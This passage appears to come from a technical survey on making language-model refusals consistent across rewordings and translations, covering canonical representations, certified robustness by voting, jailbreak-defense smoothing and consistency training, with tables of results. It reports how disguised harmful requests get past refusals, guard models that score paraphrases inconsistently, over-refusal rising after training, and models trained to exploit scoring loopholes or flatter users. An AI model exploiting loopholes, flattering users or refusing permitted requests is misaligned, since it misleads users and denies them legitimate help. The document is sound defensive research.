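F(x) = the largest value of f(gx) over all g

They compare taking the largest score across all versions of an input to turning a sheet of paper around to see whether it shows a horse. If a small change in the input moves every version's score by at most 0.01, the largest score also moves by at most 0.01.

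For refusals, this would mean checking every candidate reading of a request and refusing if any looks harmful, which would cause more false alarms. If each of 25 unreadable versions has a 0.1% chance of a high score, a harmless request has a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.999^25) of being refused. Lin and Levie point out that their method isn't limited to groups, so a developer could use paraphrases as the candidates. The decision would be exactly invariant only if every wording of a request led to the same set of candidates, and a paraphrasing model doesn't ensure that.

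The theorem has little direct bearing on text. Two different texts can't be arbitrarily close to each other, as two points can, so every function of a text is continuous in the technical sense. Exact canonical forms for text are easy to find when the group is exact. For example, if the group consists of reorderings of a shopping list, alphabetical order gives a canonical form. The obstacle for paraphrases is that they do not form a group.

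Something similar happens with text, for a much simpler reason. If a model answers the first question in a long chain of small rewordings and refuses the last, then somewhere in the chain it answers one question and refuses the next. A canonical form can prevent this only if the model makes the same decision on the entire chain.

### Language-neutral sentence representations

The canonical form could also be a list of numbers that represents what a sentence means in any language, and a classifier could decide from those numbers alone. The most extensive model that produces such lists is probably OmniSONAR, which Janeiro and colleagues built at Meta. It turns a sentence in any of more than 4,200 language varieties into 1,024 numbers.

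Training proceeded in stages. For 200 languages, an encoder compressed each sentence into one vector, and a decoder had to translate the sentence from that vector alone. The training objective also moved the vectors of translations closer together and separated them from the vectors of other sentences, including sentences written to be confusingly similar. A second encoder then learned to place sentences from thousands of other languages near the vectors of their translations.

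To measure the result, the researchers took sentences in each language and searched a pool of English sentences for the one with the closest vector. They counted an error when that sentence was not the translation.

| Test set | Languages | Error rate | Error rate with similar English sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES, better-covered languages | 80 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| FLORES, all languages | 201 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
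| Bible verses | 1,560 | 3.9% | – |
| BOUQuET | 177 | 16.4% | – |
| AfroMT | 38 | 22.3% | – |

These are large improvements over the researchers' previous system, SONAR, which had an error rate of 68.7% on the Bible verses. But the similar English sentences raise the error rate on all 201 FLORES languages almost ninefold. These sentences resemble the pairs that matter most for refusals, in which a small change of wording changes the right decision.

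The test also measures only which vector is closest. Two translations can be each other's nearest neighbors and still have slightly different vectors, and a classifier's boundary can fall between them. Rounding the numbers in each vector doesn't solve this, because 0.49 and 0.51 round to different whole numbers. If each of the 1,024 numbers had an independent 1% chance of rounding differently for two translations, the chance that all of them matched would be 0.99^1024, about 0.003%. Coarser rounding would produce more matches but would also merge requests with different meanings.

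A more direct test is whether a classifier trained in one language works in others. Janeiro and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort French sentences by topic, such as sports or health, and applied it to 199 other languages. Its accuracy in those languages averaged 99.41% of its accuracy in French. A safety classifier that transferred this well would need labeled examples in only one language.

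Similar averages across languages do not rule out flips, since the errors may fall on different sentences in each language. Distinguishing sports from health is also easier than distinguishing a general description of how car thieves work from usable instructions.

OmniSONAR's invariance comes from training data, as results on languages left out of training show most clearly. Training encoders on progressively more languages, starting with the best-resourced, reduced the error rate on unseen languages with fewer resources by up to 20 percentage points, for example from 60% to 40%. The reduction was only 2 to 5 points when the unseen languages belonged to different families from the training languages. OmniSONAR's invariance therefore does not automatically extend to unrelated languages, whereas a network that adds up a list ignores the order of any list, including those it has never processed.

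The same team also built Spectrum, which splits a document into sentences, converts each into one of these vectors, and passes the vectors to a modified version of Llama 3.2 3B. They trained Spectrum only on English, yet it scored 61% on a multilingual reading-comprehension test, a 16% improvement on the ordinary Llama model of that size. Its output depends on the document only through the vectors, so it has the form f(c(x)).

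Spectrum, however, still takes its instructions as ordinary English text, so the design covers documents the user supplies but not the request. Each sentence also gets its own vector, so "I have an egg. How long should I boil it?" produces two vectors, while the same question in one sentence produces one. The researchers did not measure refusals.

*LASA* (2026) proposes a related design inside a single model. It identifies a middle layer where activations group by meaning more than by language, trains a separate component to extract a safety signal from that layer, and makes the response depend on the signal. The design fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that harm often remains detectable in languages where refusals fail. It may well improve consistency, but the model learned that layer's organization from data, so two wordings of a request aren't guaranteed to have the same activations there.

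### Judging the response

A system can also let the model draft a response and then decide whether to show it. People can phrase a request in many ways, but a harmful answer has to contain the harmful information in some usable form. The drafts also come from one model, so they probably vary less in style than the requests do. Judging the response doesn't require working out what the user meant, which fits the view that the decision should depend on the harm an answer would enable.

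This design still isn't invariant by construction. Two wordings of a request lead to two different drafts, often in different languages, and the judge has to treat them alike. In the government testing exercise in ten languages, a model judge's labels differed from people's far more often in Japanese than in English. Basu and colleagues had a small version of the same problem when their averaged GPT-2 produced texts that matched exactly except for the swapped words, but the classifier rating them gave some matching pairs different scores.

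A developer could reduce the variation by having the model draft every answer in English and translating the draft only after a judge has checked it. The judge would work in one language, though translation could introduce errors after the check.

A judge that screens the model's responses can correct flips in only one direction. If the model answers some wordings of a harmful request, the judge can block those answers. For example, if the model answers 5% of the wordings and the judge catches 90% of those answers, 0.5% of the wordings still get an answer. But if the model refuses some wordings of a harmless request, the judge has no answer to restore. A judge that sometimes blocks good answers will add flips of this kind.

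A judge that reads only the response may also lack the information needed to decide. An answer about salt in soup, for example, doesn't show whether the user is a cook or someone who wants to ruin a flatmate's dinner. The judge would have to read the request too, and then its decision could depend on the request's wording again.

### What the guarantee rests on

The designs that handle ordinary language all contain a learned model at the point where different wordings are supposed to become the same. This suggests a general argument, which is a piece of reasoning and not an experimental result:

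1. A refusal is invariant by construction if it depends on the request only through c(x), where c gives the same result for every wording of a request.
2. To do this exactly, c has to decide which requests mean the same thing.
3. For open-ended language, only learned models can do that.
4. Therefore, the guarantee is no better than the learned model.

**Whether dependence on c is enough.** The opening premise is hard to dispute mathematically, since equal inputs to f give equal outputs. In practice, wording can still affect the response without going through c. A system might use c(x) to decide whether to allow a request and then pass the original text to a model that writes the answer. If that model has its own tendency to refuse, the user still gets different results for different wordings.

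To prevent this, the answering model would also have to receive only c(x). It would then lose the user's tone and language, and it needs to know the language to reply. A developer could supply the language separately, but then the refusal could depend on it, and the Swiss court study found that refusals can depend heavily on the output language. Exact invariance would require one component that decides whether to refuse without knowing the language and another that writes the answer but cannot refuse.

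The decision to refuse depends only on what type of harm a request involves, if any, so c does not have to decide whether two requests mean the same thing. A question about boiling eggs and one about repairing bicycles can both be labeled "harmless", even though they mean different things. But c must give every wording of a request the same label, and give different labels to requests that need different decisions.

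This task is easier, but it still doesn't guarantee invariance. The fewer labels c uses, the more of the decision it makes itself. In the extreme case it has two labels, "answer" and "refuse", and f adds nothing to the decision. A guard model is a c of this kind. Calling the system invariant by construction then assumes that the guard model is consistent, which is what the developer wanted to ensure. With 50 types of harm instead of two labels, c must still give the same label to every wording of a borderline request about car theft.

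In restricted settings, software can recognize equivalent inputs without a learned model. If a user picks options from a menu, software can determine exactly which inputs are equivalent. Decoders are exact for the encodings they cover, and word lists can handle a small artificial language such as SCAN. People can also judge whether two requests are equivalent, but they can't check millions a day, and they disagree about difficult cases. For ordinary language, Petrache and Trivedi note that functions that assign a universal meaning to every sentence are usually not explicitly known and are hard to encode usefully. This describes current knowledge and doesn't prove that no such function could exist.

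The letter-shift example also shows that a system can use a learned model and still keep its guarantee. The learned model chose among 26 candidates, but an exact rule had already determined which texts were equivalent. The guarantee is lost when the learned model has to determine the equivalence itself.

**What follows for consistency.** If c is the only route from the request to the decision, two wordings x and x′ can get different decisions only when c treats them differently. So

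P(flip) ≤ P(c(x) ≠ c(x′))

If c gives different results for 4% of pairs and half of those differences affect the decision, the model's decision changes within 2% of pairs. The model's measured consistency can therefore be higher than c's. But c limits the consistency the developer can promise in advance, and that guarantee weakens as the number of wordings grows.

The best argument for building a separate c is probably that it is easier to test. A test of refusals needs harmful prompts, translators willing to work on them, and graders who can recognize a harmful answer in every language. A test of c needs only pairs of texts that should give the same result, and most of those can be harmless. That is how Janeiro and colleagues could test their encoder in 1,560 languages, while Anthropic's standard test of refusals covers seven. A developer could also keep the same c when the main model changes,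 so the test results would stay valid longer.

Harmless text may not show how c handles harmful requests, though. OmniSONAR's error rates ranged from under 1% to over 22% across test sets, and Bible verses contain few of the words used for modern crime.

A separate c must also keep up with the model it protects. Developers will want c to be small and cheap because it runs on every request, while the main model keeps improving at reading unusual languages and formats. When the main model can interpret a wording that c can't, c may label a harmful request as harmless and pass it to a model that can answer it. This would be the mismatched generalization that *Jailbroken* described, but between two models instead of two phases of training.

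## Certificates for a limited set of rewordings

A developer who can't guarantee the same decision for every rewording can still guarantee it for some. The method is to fix a limited set of changes, such as swaps from a table of synonyms, and prove that none of them alters the model's decision on a given text. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. If S(x) is the set of texts that the allowed changes can produce from x, a certificate shows that

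f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

Long chains of small rewordings are less of a problem here, because S(x) doesn't have to be an orbit. A synonym table can list "cook" for "boil" and "make" for "cook" without listing "make" for "boil". A certificate for a question about boiling an egg then covers the version with "cook" but not the one with "make". The certificate covers every wording in S(x), whereas an ordinary test only bounds the failure rate for wordings sampled the same way as the test's own.

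For a short text, a developer can get a certificate by testing every allowed rewording. A ten-word request with two substitutes for each word has 59,049 versions, few enough to run through a small classifier. A 100-word text has 3^100 versions, or about 5 × 10^47, so certifying it requires a proof that doesn't check each one.

The first such proofs, in 2019, calculated the range of values that each layer of a small network could produce if any of the words changed. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, instead limit how steeply the output can change and how quickly that steepness can vary, but they derive these limits for only two older kinds of network. They also report "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a test of sorting questions by topic. This figure is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts on which one search program failed to find a damaging swap. It is not a certificate,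 because another program might find one.

### Random substitutions and a vote

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, certified models without looking inside them. They adapted randomized smoothing, a method from image recognition that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. A small change to a picture can't move the vote far, even if it flips the classifier's answer on that picture. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that the vote depends on a whole distribution of pictures, which a small shift can't change much. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) similarly points out that the noisy versions of two nearby inputs overlap heavily.

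For text, the noise consists of random word substitutions:

1. Build a table of synonyms. Ye and colleagues counted two words as synonyms if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
2. Give each word a larger replacement set of up to 100 related words, including itself.
3. Replace every word in the text with a random member of its replacement set, and run the classifier on the result.
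4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the most common answer as the decision.

The certificate comes from the overlap between replacement sets. Suppose "boil" and "cook" each have a set of 100 words and share 95 of them. Whichever word the user wrote, the random replacement is one of the shared words 95% of the time, and each shared word is equally likely in both cases. Only the other 5% of the vote can differ. If q1 to qn are the smallest overlaps between each word and any of its synonyms, no combination of swaps can change an answer's share of the vote by more than

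Q = 1 − q1 × q2 × ... × qn

For a text with three replaceable words and overlaps of 95%, Q = 1 − 0.95^3 = 0.14.

In the worst case, the swaps take Q away from the winning answer and give it to the runner-up. The certificate therefore requires

(winner's share) − (runner-up's share) > 2Q

When the only choices are to refuse or to answer, the two shares add up to 1, so the winner needs more than 0.5 + Q, or 64% in this example. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on this bound using the vote shares alone.

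The 5,000 votes only estimate the true shares. For 99% confidence, the method adds a safety margin of 2.3 percentage points when there are two possible answers, so the winner in the example would need about 3,330 of the 5,000 votes.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on IMDB, a set of movie reviews labeled positive or negative. They allowed every word in a review to change at once. With BERT as the classifier, 87.35% of reviews got both the right label and a certificate. Without the vote, BERT labeled 91% of reviews correctly, but a program that searched for damaging swaps reduced this to 20.1%. With a smaller network, the method reached a certified accuracy of 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the better of two layer-by-layer methods.

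On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, certified accuracy was only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% and 12.36% for the earlier methods. A classifier that gave every review the most common label would have a certified accuracy of at least 20%, because rewording a review would never change the output.

The size of the replacement sets determines how much accuracy the certificate costs. These are the results for the smaller network on IMDB:

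| Maximum size of replacement set | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Ye's team built the sets by following chains of synonyms, such as "boil" to "cook" to "make", and keeping the words closest to the original. If a whole chain fits within the size limit, all its words have the same replacement set and the overlap is 100%. The vote is then exactly invariant to swaps within the chain, as it would be after averaging over a group. But the set also includes words that mean something quite different from the original. With sets of up to 1,000 words, nearly every correct answer had a certificate, but almost a third of the answers were wrong.

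### How many votes a certificate needs

Running a large language model 5,000 times for each request would be very expensive, so systems built around them often use ten votes or fewer. The lower bound on the vote share shows whether so few votes can certify anything.

The calculation is the same as for a test with no failures, except that a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05. If all N votes are refusals, the lower bound on the true share of refusals is

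0.025^(1/N)

With seven unanimous votes, the bound is 0.025^(1/7) = 0.59, which is above one half. With five, it is 0.48, which is too low to certify the result even though the vote is unanimous. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that at least six votes are necessary. One dissent among seven votes lowers the bound to 0.42, and a vote with one dissent needs at least nine votes in total to bring the bound above one half.

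A bound above one half shows only that refusals are the majority for the user's original wording. The bound must exceed 0.5 + Q to cover swaps as well. The last column below shows how many replaceable words a unanimous vote can cover if each word has 95% overlap.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on the share | Replaceable words covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | – |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 1 |
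| 10 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 13 |

More votes don't help beyond 13 words, because Q is already above 0.5 with 14 words. Long movie reviews can get certificates only because most of their words have overlaps very close to 100%.

### Certificates for changes to any few words

A certificate can also limit the number of changed words without listing the permitted swaps. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with GPT-3.5 and reports each text's certified radius, the largest number of words that can change without altering the decision.

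In their system, a language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The system then keeps a random selection of s of the n remaining words and replaces the others with similar ones. It does this 1,000 times, groups the results by meaning, and counts only the votes from the largest group. If someone changes d words, the chance that at least one of them is among the words kept is at most

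D = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With ten words, of which the system keeps three, changing one word gives D = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. With only two possible answers, the strict condition for a certificate is that the winner's share minus D is above 0.5.

The average certified radius was 1.58 words for movie review sentences (SST-2), 3.51 for news items (AG News) and 1.16 for school math problems (GSM8K). An earlier method that blanks out words instead of replacing them reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

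These guarantees are weaker than those of Ye's team. The radius applies to the shortened text, so it doesn't cover a change that leads the language model to keep different words. Wang and colleagues also multiply D by a factor for how often a changed word affects the answer, which they estimate from the winner's share by assuming two events are roughly independent. If the winner has 75% of the vote and D is 0.3, the strict condition fails because 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. The estimated factor raises the result to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, so the system issues a certificate that depends on the independence assumption. The proof also requires the replacements to depend only on the kept words, but the synonyms of a removed word depend on that word.

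A larger certified radius isn't always better, even when the proof is sound. "How do I kill a Python process?" differs by only two words from a question about killing a person, so a certified radius of two for the harmless question would guarantee that the model also answers the harmful one. Limiting substitutions to a synonym table avoids this problem as long as the entries are true synonyms.

### Voting over paraphrases

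Single-word swaps are a small part of what people do when they rephrase a request. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) used a language model to make more varied changes. It could correct a request's spelling, change its tense, swap synonyms, summarize, paraphrase, reformat or translate it into French. The main model responded to each version, and a judge marked each response as a refusal or an answer. The system then returned a response from the majority group.

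For Vicuna 13B, a small open model, the best version of this method reduced harmful responses to one set of disguised requests from 100% to 20%. When the disguises were adapted to the defense, the reduction was smaller, from 76% to 34%. The method had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. These results are experimental, and Ji and colleagues don't offer a certificate.

The vote arithmetic still applies to paraphrases, but it proves much less. Seven refusals out of seven show, with 95% confidence, that the main model refuses at least 59% of the versions that this rewriting model would produce from this wording. If someone words the request differently, the rewriting model may produce different versions. We can calculate the overlap between the two sets of versions from the table when the changes are word substitutions, but nobody knows the overlap for a rewriting model, and it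 could be zero. Q could then be as high as 1, and no vote can exceed 0.5 + 1.

A developer could estimate the overlap for two particular wordings by checking how likely the rewriting model is to produce the same texts from both. But a certificate needs a limit that holds for every wording with the same meaning, and finding one would require a way to identify those wordings. The guarantee therefore depends on which texts the rewriting model tends to produce, not on meaning itself. If the model tends to produce near duplicates, the vote may be unanimous only because of their similarity.

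Voting also strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. If the model has an independent 90% chance of refusing each version of a request, a majority vote over seven versions results in refusal 99.7% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote results in refusal only 29% of the time, which makes the model less safe. In an audit of six open models, Pratap and colleagues found that such voting did not lower failures when the harm lay in the meaning of the request. The failure rate was 16.00%, 2.67 points above the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance.

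*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes a mathematical assumption behind the certificate for a defense that adds random character errors to copies of a prompt and votes on the responses. The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters change. The new one allows the attack to succeed with a small probability, estimated from experiments. This fits measurements better, but the guarantee holds only for attacks that resemble the measured ones. The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and the paper leaves changes of meaning to future work.

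### What a synonym table leaves out

A certificate based on one-for-one word swaps doesn't cover paraphrases that change the number of words, however large the table is. For example, it doesn't cover rewording "How long should I boil an egg?", which has seven words, as "What is the right boiling time for an egg?", which has nine. It also doesn't cover a change of word order, an added explanation or a different tone. Ye and colleagues mention words outside the table as a problem for later work, and Bouri and colleagues note that it is often unrealistic to assume that a defender knows which synonyms an attacker will use.

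Expanding the table makes the certificate cover more wordings but also adds bad swaps, such as turning "by and large" into "by and big". The certificate then guarantees the same decision even when a swap changes the meaning, and the vote becomes less accurate as more of the replacements are wrong.

Translation doesn't fit a table of words at all. "How long should I boil an egg?" and "Wie lange muss ich ein Ei kochen?" both have seven words, so we can match them by position:

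| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How | long | should | I | boil | an | egg |
| Wie | lange | muss | ich | ein | Ei | kochen |

To allow this translation as a set of swaps, the table would have to list "ein" (an) as a substitute for "boil" and "kochen" (boil) as a substitute for "egg". It would then also allow a huge number of meaningless mixtures of the two languages.

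A table of whole sentences would solve the problem of word order, but there is no longest sentence, so no finite table can contain them all. Limiting the length doesn't help much, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens. Even if only a tiny fraction of them make sense, nobody could list them with their translations.

A sentence table works for a fixed list of requests. If an application accepts only 100 standard questions, each in seven languages, a developer can run all 700 texts and check every decision. If the model has no randomness, this covers every input the application accepts.

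### Where a narrow certificate helps

Certificates suit guard models better than the main model because a guard model chooses between two labels and is often small enough to run many times. A developer may also need to certify only the "harmful" label, since hardly anyone wants to make a safe request look harmful.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry to protect a safety filter against text added to the end of a harmful request. The method removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on the full text and each shortened version. It rejects the request if the filter marks any version as harmful. If someone has added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original request, so the method rejects the longer request whenever the filter would have rejected the original.

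The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests therefore also holds for those requests with any addition of that length. That accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. With these filters, the method correctly labeled 97% and 98% of safe requests, respectively. The method needs 21 checks, but the number rises steeply if the added tokens can be anywhere in the text. Removing every combination of up to three tokens from a 50-token request takes 20,875 checks.

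Kumar and colleagues note that certificates based on synonyms don't fit this problem, because the added text can be longer than the request and doesn't have to preserve its meaning. Their own certificate doesn't cover paraphrases. Separate certificates don't automatically combine, so a developer who wants protection against both added text and paraphrases would have to prove a result that covers them together.

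Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, prove a result of this kind for a safety filter that takes text and images, covering a limited number of changed tokens together with a limited change to the image. The filter is meant to detect combinations that are harmful even though the text and the image are each harmless alone. Like Kumar's team, they certify only the "unsafe" label, and they lower the share of votes needed for that label.

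Suppose 70% of the votes are "unsafe" and the permitted changes can reduce this share by at most 45 points. The share could fall to 25%, so a filter that follows the majority gets no certificate. A filter that blocks any request with more than 10% "unsafe" votes gets one. The lower threshold will also block more harmless requests, so a developer has to measure over-refusal separately.

A certificate for a filter doesn't extend to the main model's refusals. But a developer can compute certificates while the system is in use, because voting doesn't require access to a model's internals or knowledge of the right answer. If the vote on a live request falls short of the required share, swapping a few synonyms might flip the decision. The system could send those requests to a slower model or a human reviewer.

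## Training a model to treat rewordings alike

A certificate covers only changes that someone has specified in advance. A developer can also train a model on several wordings of each request and hope that it learns to treat other wordings consistently too. Training does not guarantee this, but it works with paraphrases, translations and any other changes that can be included in a training set.

### Consistency training

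In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of prompts. Each pair had a plain request and the same request inside misleading text. A consistent model would make the same decision on both.

In the output version of the method, the model first responds to x. The developer then trains it to give that same response, y, to x′, by making this loss small:

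L = −log p(y | x′)

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, except that the model generated the target response, and did so for a different prompt. Nobody has to write refusals by hand, and if the developer later changes the policy on what to refuse, the model can generate new targets, whereas training on an old collection of refusals would reinforce the old policy.

The activation version compares internal states instead of responses. Its loss is

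L = average over layers and token positions of |h(x′) − h0(x)|²

where h(x′) is the activation of the model in training and h0(x) is the activation of the original model on the plain request. If the original activation is (3, 1) and the altered prompt produces (1, 2), the squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5, and training pulls the second activation toward the first.

Before any training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether changing a model's activations could make it ignore a user's wrong suggestion. They gave a small model multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised it only to 65%.

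Training activations at every position made the models unstable, so the researchers used only the tokens in the prompts' shared ending. That suits a request with misleading text in front of it. A translation usually shares only the marker that closes the prompt with the original, so the activation loss would apply at only one position. For translations, the output version would need someone to translate the target response, which is in the language of the plain request.

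For the refusal experiments, the researchers altered harmful requests from a public collection and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the altered one. They trained each model on between 830 and 1,330 of these flips. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on refusals that an older model had written for the altered prompts. The table shows the results for the two largest models on two tests of altered harmful requests and two tests of harmless requests that look harmful.

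| Model and training | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildguardTest | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output | 11.0% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation | 56.3% | 38.7% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, older model's refusals | 6.1% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
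| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

Output training removed most of the harmful answers, but Gemini went from refusing 1 in 50 of the WildJailbreak requests to refusing more than 1 in 4. The two over-refusal tests are small, with 86 and 105 prompts. They contain only requests that look harmful, so everyday users would see a smaller effect. Irpan and colleagues trained on harmful requests alone to keep the comparison simple. They expect mixing in harmless requests, as developers normally do, to reduce over-refusal.

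Refusals from an older model worked about as well as training targets as the model's own refusals. With the older model's refusals, Gemma gave fewer harmful answers but over-refused more, while Gemini gave more harmful answers but over-refused less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including altered prompts in the training set, regardless of which model writes the refusals. Having the model write its own targets is mainly a convenience, but a valuable one for a developer who often revises the policy.

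The two versions also change a model in different ways. During output training on the multiple-choice questions, the distance between the activations for the two prompts increased, even though the responses became more alike. A model can evidently learn to make the same decision on two wordings without representing them similarly.

### Grading the model's own attempts

Output training shows a model the response it should give to an altered prompt, but never grades the response it does give. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, add that feedback. The model in training responds to x′. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request x, then grades each token, yt, of the response:

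d = log p(yt | x′, y1, ..., yt−1) − log p0(yt | x, y1, ..., yt−1)

Here p is the model being trained and p0 is the frozen copy. Training lowers the average of d over the responses the model currently gives.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model in training has a 60% chance of opening with a word that leads to a harmful answer, and the frozen copy has a 2% chance. Then d = log(0.60/0.02) = 3.4, which is a large penalty. If the model in training has a 30% chance of opening with a refusal and the frozen copy has a 90% chance, then d = log(0.30/0.90) = −1.1, so training makes that opening more likely. The average of d is the KL divergence between the two models.

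Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others, altered in the same general style. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to 32% to 38% of the test requests. Output training reduced this to between 0% and 4.1%, and the new method to between 0% and 1.1%, so on this test the two were about equally good. They differed much more in their side effects:

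| Model and test | Before training | Output training | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, following instructions | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, science questions | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, math problems | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, science questions | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, math problems | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, following instructions | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

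After output training, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on the four-option science questions, where random guessing would score 25%, so it must have failed to give a usable answer to most of them. It also gave no harmful answers, but that is weak evidence of safety if it barely answered anything.

On-policy training did much less damage overall, but more than the "minimal" in the paper's title implies. Qwen3 8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in math.

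Output training does not always cause losses this large. In the experiments by Irpan's team, the general-knowledge scores of the two Gemma 3 models did not fall. That team trained on its pairs once, whereas Han's trained on the same 100 requests five to nine times, which probably encourages a model to memorize. The on-policy method takes more compute because the model has to write new responses at every step.

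### A comparison with weaker results

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four losses on five open models. Besides the output and activation versions, they matched the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the activations inside the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. This table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 100 altered requests from ClearHarm:

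| Model | Before training | Output | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 34% | 36% | 30% |

With 100 requests, differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance, so output training had no clear effect on any model. Matching attention weights halved the rate of harmful answers in both Gemma models but more than quadrupled it in Qwen3 4B, which had been the safest. Gautam and colleagues also list an average for activation training, 36% compared with 35% before, but elsewhere state that they did not run it on these requests.

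Both comparisons include Gemma 3 27B. Output training cut its harmful answers from 76% to 11% in one and left them at about 50% in the other. The teams altered the requests differently, so the starting rates are not comparable, but this difference hardly explains why training worked in only one case. Irpan's team trained on several times as many examples and chose the best run from a range of settings. Gautam's team adjusted the model through a small set of added weights, using 164 requests for this model. Consistency training can work, but developers can't count on it without testing the result.

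Gautam's team found almost no loss of general ability after any of the training. But the Gemma models' average scores matched their untrained scores to three decimal places after all four methods and on both training tasks. That would be very unlikely for models whose answers to other questions had changed so much, so the check may not have measured the trained versions properly.

The same study shows that stabilizing one behavior can undermine another. The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. After this training, 87% of its answers to the ClearHarm requests were harmful, up from 49%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

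### Copied errors

Consistency training teaches a model to treat altered requests the way it treats plain ones, even when it handles the plain ones wrongly. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests when they are plain and 50 when they are altered. Perfect consistency training would reduce the 50 to 10. But the model would now answer those 10 requests in every wording, and a test that compares wordings would detect no inconsistency.

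Irpan and colleagues avoided this by discarding pairs in which the model answered the plain request. A person or an automated judge has to assess those answers, so the method still needs some labels. Filtering out harmful answers also doesn't remove mistaken refusals. If the model refuses the plain version of a harmless request in the training set, it will learn to refuse the other wordings too.

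The choice of which wording counts as plain can matter a great deal across languages. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful help more often in English than in Arabic, so treating English, the obvious choice, as the plain wording and training its Arabic responses to match would have made it less safe in Arabic.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. It suppressed some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring, and strengthened others, especially the tendency to agree with the user. They call the suppressed faults brittle and the strengthened ones coherent. A fault that appears under only some wordings can disappear when the model is trained to match its behavior under the others, but if the fault appears under nearly all wordings, the model is trained toward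 it. Africa and Mani advise developers to fix coherent faults before consistency training and to repeat their safety tests afterward. Faults that arise naturally may behave differently from the deliberately trained ones in this study.

### Guard models and paraphrased responses

A guard model gives each text a safety score, so a developer can train it to give paraphrases the same score. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this for guard models that check a language model's responses. One of these models scored two refusals differently. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a 0.98, which counts as safe, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

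The label flip rate measures fragility as the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. It was calculated separately for originals that scored at most 0.25 (confidently unsafe), at least 0.75 (confidently safe) or in between (ambiguous).

| Guard model | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Safe | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
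| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
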